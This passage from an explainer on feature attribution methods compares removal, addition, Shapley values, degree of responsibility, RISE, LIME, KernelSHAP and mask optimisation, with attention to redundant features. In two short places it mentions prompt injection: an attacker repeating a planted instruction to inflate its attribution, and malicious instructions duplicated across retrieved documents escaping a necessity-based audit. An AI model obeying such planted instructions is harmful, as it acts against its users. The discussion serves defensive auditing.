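The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ are added before feature $i$. If any two of five features are enough to raise the output, adding feature $i$ raises it only when exactly one other feature is already present. There are four such sets $S$, and the fraction for each is 1! × 3!/5! = 1/20, so feature $i$ gets 4/20 = 1/5 of the credit.

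With two features, the other feature is either absent, as in single addition, or present, as in single removal, so a feature's Shapley value is the average of its two scores. For the network $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ at (1, 0.4), the removal scores are 0.6 and 0 and the addition scores are 1 and 0.4. The Shapley values are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to the total gap of 1.

Ancona and colleagues justify the Shapley value by five axioms:

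- Completeness: the scores sum to the total gap.
- Null player: a feature that the output does not depend on scores zero.
- Symmetry: two features that play the same role, with the same value and the same baseline, get the same score.
- Linearity: if the output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two sub-networks, each score is the same weighted sum of the scores on those sub-networks.
- Continuity: nearly identical inputs get nearly identical scores.

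On a continuous network, single removal satisfies all of these except completeness. For two interchangeable features, symmetry requires equal scores and completeness requires a sum of 1, so each must get 1/2. A score of zero for both therefore violates completeness.

Ancona and colleagues state that the Shapley value is the only attribution method that satisfies all five axioms. This holds only among methods that set every feature to either its actual value or its baseline, because a method that also runs the network on half-strength features can satisfy the same axioms and give different scores. The axioms also do not determine which baseline to use.

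A more practical weakness is that Shapley values don't show whether the output depends on having both features. In the table, each feature gets 1/2 both when either one suffices and when both are needed, even though removing one leaves the output intact in the first case and reduces it to zero in the second. Exact values are also feasible only for about 20 to 25 features, so in practice people estimate them from a sample of feature orders.

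### Overdetermination and the degree of responsibility

Philosophers call this situation causal overdetermination, in which an outcome has several causes and each would have been enough without the others. Chockler and Halpern illustrate it with an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. The candidate would still have won if any one voter had switched, so by a simple counterfactual test, nobody caused the victory.

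They therefore allow changes to other votes before applying the test. If five other voters switch sides, the result is 6 to 5 and each vote in the majority is decisive, so every voter in the original 11 to 0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In an election won by 6 to 5, each winning voter has a degree of 1, and in one won by 1,001 to 0, each has 1/501.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this approach with Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test from legal theory. A condition passes if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. All five features in the example pass, because each forms a sufficient pair with any other. An irrelevant feature fails, so the test separates redundant features from irrelevant ones, but it does not measure how redundant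 a feature is.

The degree of responsibility supplies that measure. If the highest degree among all the features is $1/d$, the outcome survives the removal of any $d - 1$ of them. Chockler and Halpern suggest measuring a system's fault tolerance this way. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. That supports it as an account of ordinary judgement, but not of how a network works.

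The rule takes a lot of computation, because showing that a patch needs at least three other removals means ruling out every set of one or two others. Another drawback is that the rule depends only on the smallest set that works, which *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises using a three-player game.

The same structure can occur in a film review. Suppose a classifier returns a positive label if the text contains "masterpiece", or if it contains both "funny" and "warm", and the review contains all three words. Removing "masterpiece" together with either of the other words changes the label, but no single removal does, so each word has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. "Masterpiece" has a higher Shapley value (2/3) than each of the other words (1/6) because it is enough by itself to produce a positive label.

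Another of Chockler and Halpern's examples shows a limit of all four rules. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate, so the bottle would have broken anyway. If a causal model records only who threw, the two throws are interchangeable and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree is 0. Suzy's is 1, or 1/2 if one excludes the scenario in which Billy's accurate throw misses.

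Perturbing a network's input, like using the model that records only who threw, doesn't show which cause produced the outcome. Suppose a language model copies an answer from the first of two identical passages, and would use the second only if the first were missing. The output is the same with either passage alone or with both, so every rule in the table gives the two passages equal scores. Finding out which passage the network used requires examining its inner layers.

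### The case for zero

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repetition should not earn credit. They score context units, parts of a language model's prompt such as an instruction, a retrieved passage or the user's question. In their example, a traveller asks three people the way to a café. Person A says to walk two blocks and turn left, B repeats this, and C says to take the second right. The traveller turns left. Sengupta and colleagues want A to get most of the credit, B almost none because B added nothing to what A said, and C none because C's advice does not help explain the turn.

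They worry mainly that crediting every copy suggests that several independent sources supported the output. It could also let an attacker make a planted instruction look important by repeating it. They say that if a prompt contains the same safety instruction five times, scores that ignore the overlap may give it about five times as much importance. Single addition has this problem because it gives each copy full credit. Single removal gives each copy zero, and the Shapley value gives each a fifth, so neither inflates the total.

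Their method is called RISE (redundancy score). For a context unit $C_i$, with $C_{\setminus i}$ for the rest of the prompt and $T$ for the model's output, it starts from the conditional mutual information:

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(T \mid C_i, C_{\setminus i})}{p(T \mid C_{\setminus i})}\right]$$

The fraction compares the probability of the output given the whole prompt with its probability given only the rest. If the rest already determines how likely each output is, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the unit gets no credit. The final score is the unit's share of the sum:

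$$\text{score}(C_i) = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula is a version of the necessity rule, because it measures what a unit adds when everything else is present. Unlike the single-removal score, it averages over many prompts, since a unit that never varies carries no information in this sense. Also unlike that score, it is never negative, so it cannot separate support from opposition, and it divides by the sum, which removes the scale. If every $\Delta_i$ is close to zero, small estimation errors can therefore turn into large scores.

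### Does the theory support the example?

Sengupta and colleagues state two results about repeated context that contradict each other. Two units that are exact duplicates both get zero under Corollary 1, but adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the existing units unchanged under Proposition 1. Corollary 1 also conflicts with the café example.

Suppose unit A is equally likely to be "left" or "right", and the output always matches it. With A alone in the prompt, $\Delta_A$ is one bit (the information in a fair coin toss) and A's score is 1. If we add B, an exact copy, B is redundant given A, so Proposition 1 implies that A's score stays at 1. But A adds no information beyond B, so $\Delta_A$ falls to zero (Corollary 1). In the café example, $\Delta$ would be zero for A and B, and also for C, which adds nothing once A and B have determined the turn, so no unit would get credit for the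 traveller's decision.

The chain rule for mutual information shows where Proposition 1 fails. If a new unit $C'$ adds nothing to the full existing context, then

$$I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i}, C') = I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i}) - I(C'; T \mid C_{\setminus i})$$

Adding $C'$ reduces the information credited to an existing unit $C_i$ by exactly what $C'$ could supply if $C_i$ were missing. The proposition is therefore true if $C'$ would add nothing even without $C_i$. Irrelevant text meets this condition, but a copy of something useful does not.

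The appendix proves neither result, but its lemma on groups may offer a fix. The lemma treats several units as one and splits their joint information in a fixed order. A and B together get one bit. If A comes first, it gets the whole bit and B gets zero, as in the example. Reversing the order gives the bit to B, so the user needs a reason for choosing the order, such as which passage appeared first. Averaging over both orders gives each unit half a bit, which is the Shapley value computed on information instead of the output.

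According to the same lemma, a group's information equals that of a single member if the other members add nothing to it. This is false for exact duplicates under the paper's own definition, which gives the group one bit and each member zero.

Sengupta and colleagues also propose a selector that shortens prompts. It always keeps the most recent units, then ranks the older ones by how much information each adds to the recent ones. The ranking does not compare the older units with each other, so two identical old passages get the same high score and the selector may keep both, although Sengupta and colleagues say it suppresses overlap. Recomputing the ranking after each choice would prevent this duplication.

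### What the experiments found

Sengupta and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2 on questions about short passages. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt and compared the scores only when the output stayed the same. Rank stability measures how little the ranking of the units changed, and splitting measures how much credit spread across duplicates.

| Method | Rank stability (higher is better) | Overlap of the top five units (higher is better) | Splitting (lower is better) |
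|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE (redundancy score) | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The new method split credit less than perturbation did, but attention weights outperformed it on all three measures. The researchers argue that lower stability is expected because the score is designed to move credit away from copies. The appendix gives different figures for the same method, with splitting between 0.06 and 0.10 and rank stability between 0.69 and 0.74.

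In a second test, they compared how much the log-probability of the answer fell after removing the two highest-ranked units and after removing the two lowest-ranked ones. The average difference was 3.79 for both RISE (redundancy score) and leave-one-out, with the same spread. The two methods also had identical results on a measure of how credit splits across overlapping passages. These matches would be expected if RISE is leave-one-out in another form.

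One printed example shows the opposite. Perturbation gave the question 0.92 of the credit, while a lightweight version of RISE (redundancy score) gave it almost none. Sengupta and colleagues explain the low score by saying that removing the question disrupts the output regardless of the evidence. But the question usually can't be inferred from the other units, so their formula should give it a high score. The lightweight version may therefore not measure what the formula defines, and the experiments are weak evidence for the theory.

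### The case for sharing

Khakzar and colleagues wanted their two redundant patches to get equal credit, and they argue that both score zero because importance is defined by removal. Completeness gives the equal-credit view a practical advantage, because a redundant group cannot be left out of the results if the scores have to account for the whole output.

Sharing credit among copies can misrank features, however, because each copy's score shrinks as the number of copies grows. Suppose a statement appears ten times, and any one copy raises the output by 1 while additional copies add nothing. A separate feature adds 0.2. Each copy has a Shapley value of 0.1, so the separate feature ranks first, although the repeated statement matters five times as much. Adding the copies' scores together restores the correct order, but the user has to know which features are copies.

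A Shapley value of zero can also be misleading. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two features is present, and 0 if both or neither are. Each feature raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0 when both are present. Yet removing either feature from the full input changes the output from 0 to 1.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

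*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader limit on methods that are both complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The limit concerns how well someone who sees only the scores can tell how the output responds to a small change in a feature.

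Two networks can respond differently to a feature $x$ and still give it the same score, even when it is their only feature. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One network returns $x$. Another rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling. Completeness fixes the score at 1 for both, but increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises the first network's output and lowers the second's. A third network that rises from 0 to 1 early and then stays flat would also get a score of 1.

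The general theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. The feature can take a range of values around its current one, and the baseline places some weight outside the neighbourhood being studied.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Reasonably large networks with ReLU units, which return zero for negative values, meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviour.

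Suppose the user wants to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Under these assumptions, the probabilities of recognising each kind correctly sum to at most 1 in the worst case over all such models, which is no better than random guessing.

The theorem does not show that the scores are wrong about the total gap, or that no method can satisfy the axioms. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem is also not a reason to prefer single removal. It does not cover that method, because single removal is not complete in general, but in the example with one feature, single removal also gives a score of 1 for all three networks.

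People do draw the conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival outcome.

They also tested whether trained networks are better behaved than the worst case. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each, and moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP (a family of methods for estimating Shapley values) and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image results are less informative about larger features because the researchers scored single pixels and approximated SHAP by masking groups of pixels.

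They propose defining the question precisely and then running the network on inputs chosen to answer it. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, they calculate that for ten features, about 20,000 forward passes can detect a 1 percent change in the output with over 90 percent probability and no false alarms.

According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of correlated features can have every property its users want. Two equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated group, in which case a faithful ranking must differ between them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with a single correlated group, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

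### Choosing a rule for the task

For debugging, knowing whether a feature is sufficient on its own is usually more useful than splitting credit equally. Suppose an X-ray classifier can predict a disease from either a shadow on the lung or a hospital's watermark. On an image with both, removing only the watermark doesn't change the prediction, so its single-removal score is zero. The watermark alone is enough for the prediction, so its single-addition score is 1, which reveals the fault. The removal score is also useful because it finds features that work only in combination. The Shapley value combines the two cases in one score.

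Necessity is the right rule for deleting inputs, such as passages from a long prompt, as long as one deletes a single unit at a time and then recomputes the scores. Two duplicates both score 0, but once one is deleted, the other's score rises to 1. Deleting every unit that scores 0 in one step would remove both. The degree of responsibility is worth computing when several inputs may fail together, as with sensors, because it gives the number of inputs that can be lost without changing the prediction.

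Giving a redundant feature zero credit is most dangerous when auditing sources. If the same malicious instruction appears in two retrieved documents and either copy is enough to change the output, a necessity test gives both documents zero credit, because removing only one has no effect. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for each document, and it stays above zero for any number of copies.

If the audit has to divide a payment or a fixed amount of credit, the shares must add up to the total, which is a reason to use the Shapley value. The auditor should then group the documents by source before computing it. Otherwise, one of two sources with identical information could submit its document twice and raise its share from a half to two thirds.

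## Removing features in combination

Removing one feature leaves its substitutes in place. In the network $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ at (1, 1), removing $i_1$ lowers the output only if $i_2$ has already been set to its baseline. Methods that remove features in many combinations run the network on some inputs where the substitutes are absent, so they can detect the feature's effect.

An image of 196 patches has about $10^{59}$ combinations of patches, so every method has to choose among them. Some methods average over random combinations, which gives each redundant feature a share of the credit. Others search for one combination with a large effect, which usually gives all the credit to one of the redundant features.

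### Adding features in random orders

An exact Shapley value averages over every order in which the features can be added. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes approximating it by averaging over a small random sample of orders.

1. Run the network on the baseline and on the full input, and store both outputs.
2. Draw a random order of the $N$ features.
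3. Start from the baseline and put in the features one at a time in that order, running the network after each. Credit each feature with the change in the output when it arrives.
4. Repeat for $m$ orders and average each feature's credits.

Suppose any one of five features is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. In each order, the first feature added gets a credit of 1 and the others get 0, so each feature's average credit approaches 1/5. After $m$ random orders, the standard error of each average is $0.4/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.04 for 100 orders and 0.01 for 1,600.

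The credits in each order sum exactly to the total gap because the intermediate outputs cancel. Completeness therefore holds after a single order, when the scores are still almost entirely due to chance, so it cannot be used to check whether the sample is large enough. Comparing the averages from two separate halves of the sample is a better check.

It also helps to record how many features were already present when each credit arose. Ancona and colleagues use the fact that the Shapley value weights all these counts, from 0 to $N - 1$, equally. A feature that gets its credit mostly when few others are present has substitutes, while one that gets it when most others are present depends on them. This breakdown distinguishes the two-feature cases, which both have a Shapley value of 1/2, without any extra forward passes.

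Precise estimates can require a very large sample. In 2019, Ancona and colleagues needed reference values to test faster methods. For a network that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, they computed exact values, which took $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ forward passes per person. For 50 images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, they sampled orders until the values converged, using about 6 million passes in all.

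### Fitting a linear model to random masks

Surrogate methods use the coefficients of the fitted model as the scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known one, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A mask $z$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks each feature as present or absent.

1. Divide the input into features, such as words or image segments.
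2. For each mask, draw at random how many features to keep, and then which ones.
3. Build the input that each mask describes, with grey in place of the missing segments, and store the network's output for it.
4. Weight each mask by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the altered input and the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Choose at most $K$ features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero. Then fit a linear model to those features by least squares.

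The weighting in step 4 can undo the benefit of removing features together. The network $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ at (1, 1) has only four masks. Its output is 0 when both features are absent and 1 otherwise, and the weights decide which coefficients fit best:

| Weight with both present | Weight with one present | Weight with none present | Coefficient of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
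| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When all perturbed inputs have equal weight, LIME's coefficients match the Shapley values. As the weight of the input with every feature removed falls, the coefficients shrink to the scores obtained by removing one feature at a time. A small kernel width $\sigma$ therefore confines the fit to the plateau around the original input. Refitting LIME to the same outputs with a larger $\sigma$ shows whether this has happened.

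The limit $K$ can also exclude redundant features. Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ to 10 for an image classifier. Each segment in a large interchangeable group has a small coefficient, so the whole group can fall outside the top ten.

Ribeiro and colleagues fit the linear model to probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) considers logits the more natural target because a logit, like a linear model's output, can be any real number. It also notes that the coefficients then describe something further from the final decision. The logit is the better target when the output layer has saturated.

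Researchers disagree about how much the random choice of masks matters. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of its weights, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty users should not overlook. Running LIME with several random seeds shows how much the choice matters for a given input, but this can be slow. In 2016, one explanation of the Inception image classifier took about ten minutes.

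### Weights that give the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked which weights would make this kind of regression return Shapley values. For a mask with $s$ of $N$ features present, the answer is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{N - 1}{\binom{N}{s}\, s\, (N - s)}$$

For five features, a mask with one or four present has a weight of 0.2, and a mask with two or three has a weight of about 0.067. LIME gives more weight to masks close to the full input, whereas these weights are the same for nearly empty and nearly full masks. Redundant features show their effect in the nearly empty masks.

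The weight is infinite when $s$ is 0 or $N$, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly on the baseline and on the full input. The procedure, KernelSHAP, builds this in as a constraint:

1. Store the outputs on the baseline, $f(b)$, and on the full input, $f(x)$.
2. Draw masks with between 1 and $N - 1$ features present, and run the network on each.
3. Fit $f(b) + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the outputs by weighted least squares, requiring the $\phi_i$ to sum to $f(x) - f(b)$.
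4. Report the $\phi_i$ as estimates of the Shapley values.

If step 2 already draws masks in proportion to $\pi(z)$, step 3 has to weight them equally, or the weights count twice.

At (1, 0.4), the two-feature network outputs 1 with the first feature alone and 0.4 with the second alone. The two scores must sum to 1, and the best fit under that constraint is 0.8 and 0.2, which are the Shapley values. Each score is 0.2 below the output for its feature alone.

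Whether regression works better than sampling random orders depends on the problem. Lundberg and Lee compared them on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of a hundred. Regression came closer to the Shapley values with fewer runs of the model, particularly with a regulariser, a penalty that favours small or zero coefficients. On handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found KernelSHAP, which uses regression, less accurate than sampling orders.

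They suspect that its linearity assumption fails on complex networks. But they ran it without a regulariser, and they note that this version converges to the exact Shapley values given enough masks. A more likely cause is that the regression has to estimate 784 coefficients at once without the penalty that helped on the trees, so it is safer to run both methods and compare them when an input has hundreds of features.

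### Averaging masks by their output

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dispense with the regression. Their method, RISE (random masks), scores a pixel by the average output over the masks that keep it:

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\big]$$

Here $M$ is a random mask, and $x \odot M$ is the image with each pixel multiplied by its mask value. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the steps are:

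1. Fill a grid of 7 by 7 cells with ones and zeros, each with probability 1/2.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending the values between neighbouring cells so that the mask has no sharp edges.
3. Cut out a square of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position.
4. Multiply the image by this mask, run the network, and store the probability of the class.
5. Multiply the mask by that probability and add it to a running total.
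6. After the last mask, divide the total by the number of masks times the average mask value.

Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking each pixel independently because small scattered changes can cause large, erratic changes in the output, and because there would be far more masks to sample.

They compared the method with three others on the ImageNet validation set, using deletion and insertion curves. These are their results for ResNet-50:

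| Method | Area under deletion curve (lower is better) | Area under insertion curve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE (random masks) | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |

The order was the same on VGG16. Occlusion came last on both networks, as one would expect if photographs contain redundant evidence. But the methods used very different numbers of forward passes. RISE used 8,000 random masks on ResNet-50, LIME used 1,000 masks, and occlusion moved a 64-pixel-wide window 8 pixels at a time through about 440 positions. The experiment does not show how much of the advantage comes from combining regions and how much from the extra passes.

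These 2018 results are for older networks, but newer tests have not overturned them. RISE, which uses random masks, still came second in the 2026 comparison by Møller and colleagues.

Petsiuk and colleagues show several noisy maps as failures, and attribute the noise partly to using only a sample of the possible masks. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, nevertheless says the soft masks produce noise-free maps.

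A pixel that has no effect on the output scores the average output over all masks, not zero. A pixel's average effect is its score minus the average output over the masks that drop it, and computing it takes no extra forward passes.

### How much to mask

The share of features that each mask keeps decides how much redundancy the average can reveal. Suppose any one of $n$ features is enough to hold the output at 1, and each mask keeps each feature independently with probability $q$. A feature then makes a difference only if the other $n - 1$ are all absent, so its average effect is

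$$(1 - q)^{n - 1}$$

| Share of features kept | 2 interchangeable features | 5 interchangeable features | 10 interchangeable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Masks that keep half the features give each of two interchangeable features a score equal to its Shapley value. With five interchangeable features, each gets less than a third of its Shapley value, and with ten, each gets about a fiftieth. Half-masking can therefore miss evidence that an input repeats many times.

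A small effect matters because sampling noise can change the ranking. With five interchangeable features, each masked half the time, the expected RISE (random masks) score is 1 for each of the five and 0.969 for an irrelevant feature. With 4,000 masks, chance variation in how many keep a given feature is enough alone to move its score by about 0.016, half the 0.031 difference between the two scores.

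Much of this noise comes from the last step of the procedure, which divides every pixel's total by the same number. Dividing instead by the sum of the mask values at that pixel makes the redundant features score exactly 1 and cuts the noise on the irrelevant ones to about 0.004. With ten interchangeable features even this fails, because about one irrelevant feature in seven would happen to score 1 as well. (These figures assume that each feature is fully on or fully off, so they are only a guide to the method's smooth masks.)

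Keeping fewer features also has drawbacks. If all $n$ features are needed together and each is kept with probability $q$, the average effect of each is $q^{n-1}$. With five features and $q = 0.2$, this is only 0.0016. An image with 80 percent of its patches missing is also far from anything in the training data, so more of the output reflects the masking itself.

No single rate suits both redundant and jointly necessary features. Averaging the effect over all rates from 0 to 1 gives

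$$\int_0^1 (1 - q)^{n - 1}\, dq = \frac{1}{n}$$

which is the Shapley value. A practical approximation is to divide the masks among several rates, such as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and compute each feature's effect at every rate. An effect that grows as the masks keep less is a sign of redundancy. A published map should also state the masking rate, since Sarpong and Commey count the distribution of perturbations among the choices that define an attribution method.

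### Optimising a single mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for one informative mask instead of averaging many. Each pixel $u$ gets a value $m_u$ between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept), and $x_m$ is the resulting image. A deletion search looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the output, and a preservation search looks for the smallest region that maintains it:

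$$\text{deletion:}\ \min_m\ \lambda \sum_u (1 - m_u) + f(x_m) \qquad \text{preservation:}\ \min_m\ \lambda \sum_u m_u - f(x_m)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of each pixel deleted or kept. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two searches give opposite answers on the network $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ at (1, 1):

| Features kept | Deletion objective | Preservation objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | −0.8 |
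| One | 1.1 | **−0.9** |
| None | **0.2** | 0 |

Each search chooses the mask with the lowest value, shown in bold. The deletion search has to remove both features, so its mask shows both. The preservation search keeps only one, because keeping the second would increase the penalty without raising the output. Deletion is therefore better for finding redundant evidence, provided that $\lambda$ is not too high. When $\lambda$ is above 0.5 in this example, the penalty for removing both features is larger than the resulting drop in output, so the search deletes nothing.

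The search adjusts the mask step by step, using the gradient of the output. That gradient is zero on a plateau, so it gives no direction for adjusting the mask when a deletion search starts from the whole image. Fong and Vedaldi instead start by blurring the smallest central disc that suppresses 99 percent of the class score, so the search begins below the plateau.

Optimisation also finds masks that exploit quirks of the network. "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation" shows one failed example where the mask created swirls along the rim of a cup, and another where it added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole in the picture. The paper's method reduces this problem by blurring regions rather than painting them one colour, enlarging a coarse 28 by 28 mask, penalising abrupt changes in the mask, and shifting the image slightly at random. With these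 measures, 300 steps were enough to produce an explanation for GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014.

In one picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon. Blurring the spoon lowered the class score more than blurring the jar of sauce, and Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training pictures for that class contain more spoons than jars.

### Fixing the size of the mask

The price $\lambda$ has no natural value, and different prices give different masks. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the mask's area instead:

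1. Choose an area, such as 5 percent of the image.
2. Find the smooth mask of that area that gives the highest class score when everything outside it is blurred.
3. Repeat for larger areas. Fong and colleagues used 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent.
4. Report the smallest area whose score reaches a chosen threshold, such as the score of the whole image.

The optimisation holds the mask's area constant by sorting its values and penalising any difference from a list with the right numbers of zeros and ones. Each area takes 1,600 steps, so six areas take 9,600. Each step requires a forward pass and a gradient computation. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) describes training a second network to predict the mask in one forward pass, which takes less computation.

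Suppose either of two patches can maintain the score on its own, and each covers 10 percent of the image. A mask covering 10 percent of the image can then reach the threshold with one patch, and the procedure stops without including the other. This is why extremal perturbation had the most negative correlation in the redundant-patch test by Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues.

Fong and colleagues report that in 98.45 percent of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the threshold. They take this to mean that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. The figure is less informative than it looks, because when an image reaches the threshold at one of the smallest areas, there are few or no smaller areas to compare.

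They also ran the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map falls on the right object. On the VOC photographs with VGG16, extremal perturbation scored 88.0 percent, RISE (random masks) 86.9 and Grad-CAM 86.6. With ResNet-50, extremal perturbation scored 88.9, behind Grad-CAM at 90.4 and contrastive excitation backprop, a gradient-based method, which led with 90.7. The game does not test for redundancy, since a map that marks only one of a dog's eyes still counts as a hit.

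### Searching again in what remains

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of features that preserve the network's decision when all other features are missing. Their search needs only the network's outputs, and they applied it to text, images and DNA.

1. Choose a threshold that the output has to reach.
2. Remove the feature whose absence leaves the output highest. Continue from the reduced input until no features are left, and record the order.
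3. Starting from the empty input, restore the features in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. The restored features form a sufficient subset.
4. Mask that whole subset in the original input and search again. Stop when the remaining features no longer reach the threshold.

Suppose either $a$ or $b$ is enough for an output of 1 and $c$ has no effect. Removing any one feature leaves the output at 1, so the first choice is arbitrary. If the search removes $a$ first, it must remove $c$ next, because the output now depends on $b$. It then removes $b$. Restoring $b$ brings the output back to 1, so the first subset is $\{b\}$. With $b$ masked, the second search returns $\{a\}$. Masking both $a$ and $b$ brings the output to 0, so the procedure ends. The two subsets include both redundant features and exclude the irrelevant one.

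*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022), which applies the method to models of program code, lists three conditions for the collection: each subset reaches the threshold alone, no smaller part of it does, and the features left over do not. A subset that meets the second condition may not be the smallest one that reaches the threshold. For $\max(0.6a, \min(b, c))$ with all features at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the first search starts by removing $a$ and returns $\{b, c\}$, although $a$ alone reaches the threshold.

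Masking the whole subset can also prevent the search from finding a second subset that shares a feature with the first. The DNA detector discussed earlier requires a TAL1 motif and at least one of two copies of a GATA1 motif. The first search returns the TAL1 motif and one GATA1 copy. If both are masked, the other GATA1 copy cannot produce a detection without the TAL1 motif, so the search stops without reporting that copy. Masking only one member of the subset at a time solves this, because when the first GATA1 copy is masked and the TAL1 motif is kept, the next search finds the second copy.

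### Occlusion by causal responsibility

Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Explanations for Occluded Images*, turn the degree of responsibility into an image method. The definition would require testing an enormous number of pixel combinations, so they work from large regions down to small ones:

1. Divide the image at random into a few regions, such as four.
2. Run the network with different combinations of regions masked, and compute each region's degree of responsibility for the label. Four regions have only 16 combinations.
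3. Divide the regions with high responsibility into smaller ones and repeat.
4. Start again with other random divisions and average the results, so that no single set of borders determines the map.
5. Add pixels in order of responsibility until the network returns the original label.

If two of the four regions each contain enough evidence for the label, masking either one alone doesn't change the label, but masking both does. Each of these two regions has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and the other two have 0. The responsibility map includes both regions, but the final set of pixels may contain evidence from only one, because step 5 stops as soon as the label returns. The map is therefore worth keeping for users who care about redundancy.

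The method was designed for photographs of partly hidden objects. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) followed it with *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, which looks for several sufficient regions in an image instead of one. *3D ReX* (2025) extends the approach to three-dimensional brain scans.

### Scores for pairs of features

Even exact Shapley values give only one number per feature, so they cannot show which features substitute for each other. Lundberg and Lee use a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. With both symptoms present, each has a Shapley value of 1. A reader could not tell from these two values that removing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5.

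The missing information is in the interaction between the two. For features $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of other features that are present, let

$$J_{ij}(S) = F(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) + F(x_{S \cup \{j\}}) - F(x_{S \cup \{i,j\}}) - F(x_S)$$

For the two symptoms this is 5 + 5 − 2 − 0 = 8. A positive value means that the features' joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means that it is larger. Much of the literature uses the opposite sign. When $S$ contains all the other features, $J_{ij}(S)$ equals the pair score $I_{ij}$ from the tests for redundancy.

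Averaging over different sets $S$ finds redundancy that $I_{ij}$ misses. One can estimate the average for a pair by repeatedly drawing a size between 0 and $N - 2$ with equal probability, drawing a random set $S$ of that size from the other features, and running the network on the four inputs in the formula. If any one of three features is enough to produce the output, $I_{ij}$ is 0 for every pair of them, because the third feature keeps the output unchanged. The averaged score is 0.5, because the third feature is missing from $S$ in half the draws.

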